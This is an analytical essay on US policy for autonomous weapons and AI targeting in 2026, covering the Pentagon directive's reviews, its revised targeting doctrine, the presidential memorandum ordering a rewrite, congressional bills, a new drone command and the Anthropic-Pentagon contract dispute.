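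Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing or legal review. The exemption also covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption. However, aircraft also count as materiel, and the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 were crewed. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

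The part about responsibility is much shorter. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive also incorporates ethical principles under which personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. These personnel include designers and testers as well as commanders and operators, but the directive does not divide the responsibility among them or set any penalty. Any penalty for a mistaken attack would have to come from military law or ordinary discipline.

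The reviews do make it easy to tell who is responsible for some early decisions. If a weapon passes both, an investigator could identify the four senior officials who approved it. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows who set Lavender's threshold, and the directive at least prevents that kind of anonymity for weapons that must be reviewed.

### Conditions for control and the software left out

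The directive addresses all four conditions for control at the moment of attack, though none of them completely.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Operators of supervised autonomous weapons must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs | Any minimum time for a decision, and any chance to intervene with an unsupervised weapon |
| Information | Displays that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the state of the system | Independent evidence about the target |
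| Authority to refuse | Appropriate care in using the weapon | Protection for an operator who refuses, and any limit on how many attacks a superior may expect |
| A stop that works | Clear procedures for switching functions off, and a weapon that ends an attack or asks for input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area | A working link to the weapon after launch |

The American rule does the most to meet the last condition. A weapon must stop or ask an operator before it goes outside its limits, much as a drone would at the edge of a cell on Carey's map. The information the rule requires is mainly about the machine, and would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

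The directive's main purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This is the right concern for a missile that turns towards the wrong ship, but it fits the Minab strike poorly because the missiles hit the building that planners had selected. A lawyer could reply that nobody intended to target children, but better guidance or a more reliable seeker would not have protected the children.

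The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that recommends targets largely falls outside it. It covers a program for finding or ranking targets if the program is built into a weapon, but apparently not a separate program that sends recommendations to a headquarters, as Maven does. In the invented strike, the directive would have required realistic testing of the missile but not of the software that gave the house a score of 87. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, calls this a regulatory gap. He wants the Pentagon to apply a single standard of meaningful human control to developing and selecting targets as well as to attacks.

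### "Always in the loop"

Under the directive, people exercise the required human judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The requirement "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures the armed forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June, in a story carried by NDTV. According to a new chapter on the future, current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions, but a change is expected to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

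When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's reply and the chapter can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The official also referred only to "critical" decisions, which leaves somebody to decide which decisions need a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically under fixed rules may not count as AI, though nobody approves each burst. The directive does not require the Pentagon to continue the practice the official described.

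Other rules sometimes require a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes an Army colonel who told reporters in 2021 that his colleagues working on defences against small drones "don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". That requirement came from the rules of engagement, which the military can change without amending the directive. By February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

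Moving a person from approving attacks to monitoring them makes a large difference once attacks come faster than the person can examine them. Suppose a system proposes twelve attacks a minute and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to examine each, so the supervisor can examine only three a minute. The other nine must wait if every attack needs approval, but they go ahead unexamined if the system initiates attacks and the supervisor only monitors. In the second case, the record may still list the supervisor as responsible for all twelve.

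The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", though it does not supply them. It expects software to help check intelligence by comparing data from several sources. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, the kind of check that might have saved the school in Minab.

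The doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area. This responsibility comes with the post, so it would be the same if a machine initiated the attack. Like Walsh's survey experiment, this is evidence against Wu's idea that blame requires a human in the loop. The official's reply to Bloomberg supports the other part of Wu's thesis, about legitimacy, because the official mentioned the human in the loop when a reporter raised the prospect of machines starting attacks.

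### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the public might not see that notice.

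There is no public text to compare with the 2023 wording, but the memorandum gives some idea of what Trump wanted. It requires the update to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires AI to be "controllable", and never uses the phrase "human judgment". Controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Correcting the software a week after a mistaken strike could arguably satisfy this definition. The principles in the 2023 directive also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If the new directive adopted only the memorandum's definition, it would do less to ensure that people could stop an attack.

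The memorandum also covers AI throughout the national security agencies, so targeting software that the directive leaves out would have to be reliable and controllable too. Its accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but it does not establish who is responsible for an attack on the wrong building.

Trump's memorandum may also have removed one of the few American rules that required a human in the loop. DiNapoli cites a White House framework from 2024 that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance", which presumably included this framework. The defence act for 2025 still contains Congress's policy that people must take positive action to carry out a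 president's nuclear decision.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill with stricter rules, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's reviews into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, and to intervene or end its operation. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version, finished five days earlier, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but would leave more of the decisions to it.

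The Senate text would help with both control and responsibility. A means of intervention lets operators act on their doubts, and a record of the machine's reasons could show whether the operator had been misled. The text would be hard to apply to a drone sent beyond radio range, unless an automatic stop at a boundary counts as a means of intervention. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and was not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces. But its draft would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

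### Responsible for a decision nobody made

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's recognition that human judgment matters, but complained that the update repeated the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clarify it. Because the directive does not define "appropriate", an hour of watching a field and a glance at a map might both qualify. A defender of the wording could say that a gun defending a ship and a drone searching a village need different amounts of judgment, so no single number would suit both. That is a good reason to leave a number out of the directive, but a weaker reason not to require one for each weapon, since the officials who review the weapon could set it.

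On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, makes a similar argument about supervised weapons for the Modern War Institute, writing that American policy "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". A weapon that acts by default may finish an attack before its supervisor can understand what it is doing. In Oktenli's view, the weapon has then acted without authority, and the commander is responsible for the result of a decision he or she never made.

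This describes political attribution without operational control very well, but it goes a little too far, because a commander who studied the area before activating the weapon did make a decision. Oktenli proposes requiring human approval only for the attacks where a chance to reconsider matters most. A system could gather data or change position by itself, but it would have to hold any strike that risked irreversible harm, then abort it if nobody approved it in time.

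DiNapoli criticises the concept of the loop itself. Whether a person is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. A fighter pilot who assigns tasks to an unmanned aircraft is equally hard to classify. The concept also sets no standard for how much the person must contribute, so the person who gave the final approval at Minab was in the loop however little they had seen. DiNapoli thinks the concept encourages policymakers to add a person at the end of the process and neglect what other people do earlier.

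### Testing, rules of engagement and the choice of weapon

DiNapoli nevertheless believes that the Pentagon in effect already applies meaningful human control, "albeit in a disjointed form", through different measures at different stages. His view is close to the best defence of the directive. Testers can reject a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Senior officers write rules of engagement governing when a weapon may attack, and a commander decides whether it suits the place and the target. If each of them does the job well, an attack can reflect a great deal of human judgment even though nobody approves it at the last minute.

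The reply rebuts critics who think that only a final approval counts as a decision. But it makes the operator's safeguards depend on offices far from the battlefield, and the evidence from 2026 raises doubts about those offices.

In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) gives the survey answers of one official from each project. Six of the ten teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teams apply the guidelines had filled only three of its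 ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters, because the directive relies on monitoring to discover when a fielded weapon needs new tests.

Liang reports that the administration also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that oversees operational testing. This office sets the standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether major weapons have met them. With much less money, it would have to test fewer weapons or test each less thoroughly, just as the Pentagon is trying to buy more of them.

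Hegseth has also pressed for faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order of 28 September on weapons against drones. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable because soldiers waiting for a defence against drones may be killed before it arrives. The order also forbids the services to repeat a safety review when nothing important has changed, which should not reduce safety.

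More worryingly, an official who rejects a request must attach a signed explanation and send it to a joint task force. If approvals need no comparable explanation, the official has the same incentive to approve as the officer in the invented strike, who must give her superior written reasons only when she refuses. Requiring reasons for both decisions would remove that incentive without extending the deadline.

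### One command for drones

A new headquarters may eventually take over many of these early decisions. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command begin initial operations by 1 October.

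Sources disagree on whether creating the new command requires Congress to act. Vincent says such a command requires a statute. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president may create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the annual defence bill as uncertain. The Pentagon's planners have written that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

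A single commander would be easier to hold responsible for a badly chosen drone than the several services and offices that now share the work. But that commander would also be under pressure to field drones quickly. The Senate's proposal for a similar command would give the command authority over operational testing. The people trying to field a weapon by a deadline could then also decide whether it worked, unless the independent test office had enough staff to check them.

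### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that makes an AI model can also control how the military uses it, by writing limits into the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked about the military's use of Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses and try to restrict them.

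The Pentagon then asked AI companies to permit use of their products for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies, but it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, but gave the military up to six months to switch.

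Anthropic challenged the measures in court on 9 March. A district court in California temporarily blocked them on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court's decision undid the first ruling.

The Pentagon's case is partly about who has the right to make military decisions. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to a defence secretary and a president, and through them to Congress and the voters. If Anthropic could forbid a lawful use, it would help decide how the country fights without having to answer to anyone for a defeat. It might also change its limits for commercial reasons, or during a war. Trump's memorandum addresses this fear by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's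 knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, and with temporary exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

Anthropic bases its case on what its product can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but considers current models too unreliable to power them. The developer of a model usually knows more about how it fails than a general does. On this view, Anthropic was describing a technical limit, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it specifies a maximum speed, and was not taking over military command. Its restriction on autonomous weapons would also have preserved military control over each attack, because people would still have made the final decision to use force. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in an autonomous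 weapon, so the company was refusing permission for a future use.

An aircraft's maximum speed is an imperfect comparison, because engineers can test it and an air force can repeat the test. Whether a model is reliable enough depends on the weapon, the target and the alternatives. A model that should not choose targets in a city might be good enough to intercept unmanned boats at sea, but Anthropic's refusal ruled out both uses. The directive already makes senior officials responsible for distinguishing between such uses, after tests that a company could not run alone.

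The Pentagon's argument from accountability also has a weakness. It says the department should have control because its officials answer for the results, but more than nine months after Minab, nobody had publicly done so. A vendor's limit is a poor substitute for an investigation, but it can prevent some mistakes before they happen.

Taking control away from the vendor also gives the Pentagon more to do. An unannounced update could invalidate months of testing, so it makes sense for the government to approve changes. But suppose the developer discovers that its model often mistakes schools for barracks. It can warn the Pentagon and offer a correction, but it is not allowed to switch the model off. Someone in the department then has to understand the warning, test the correction and decide whether commanders should keep using the old version in the meantime.
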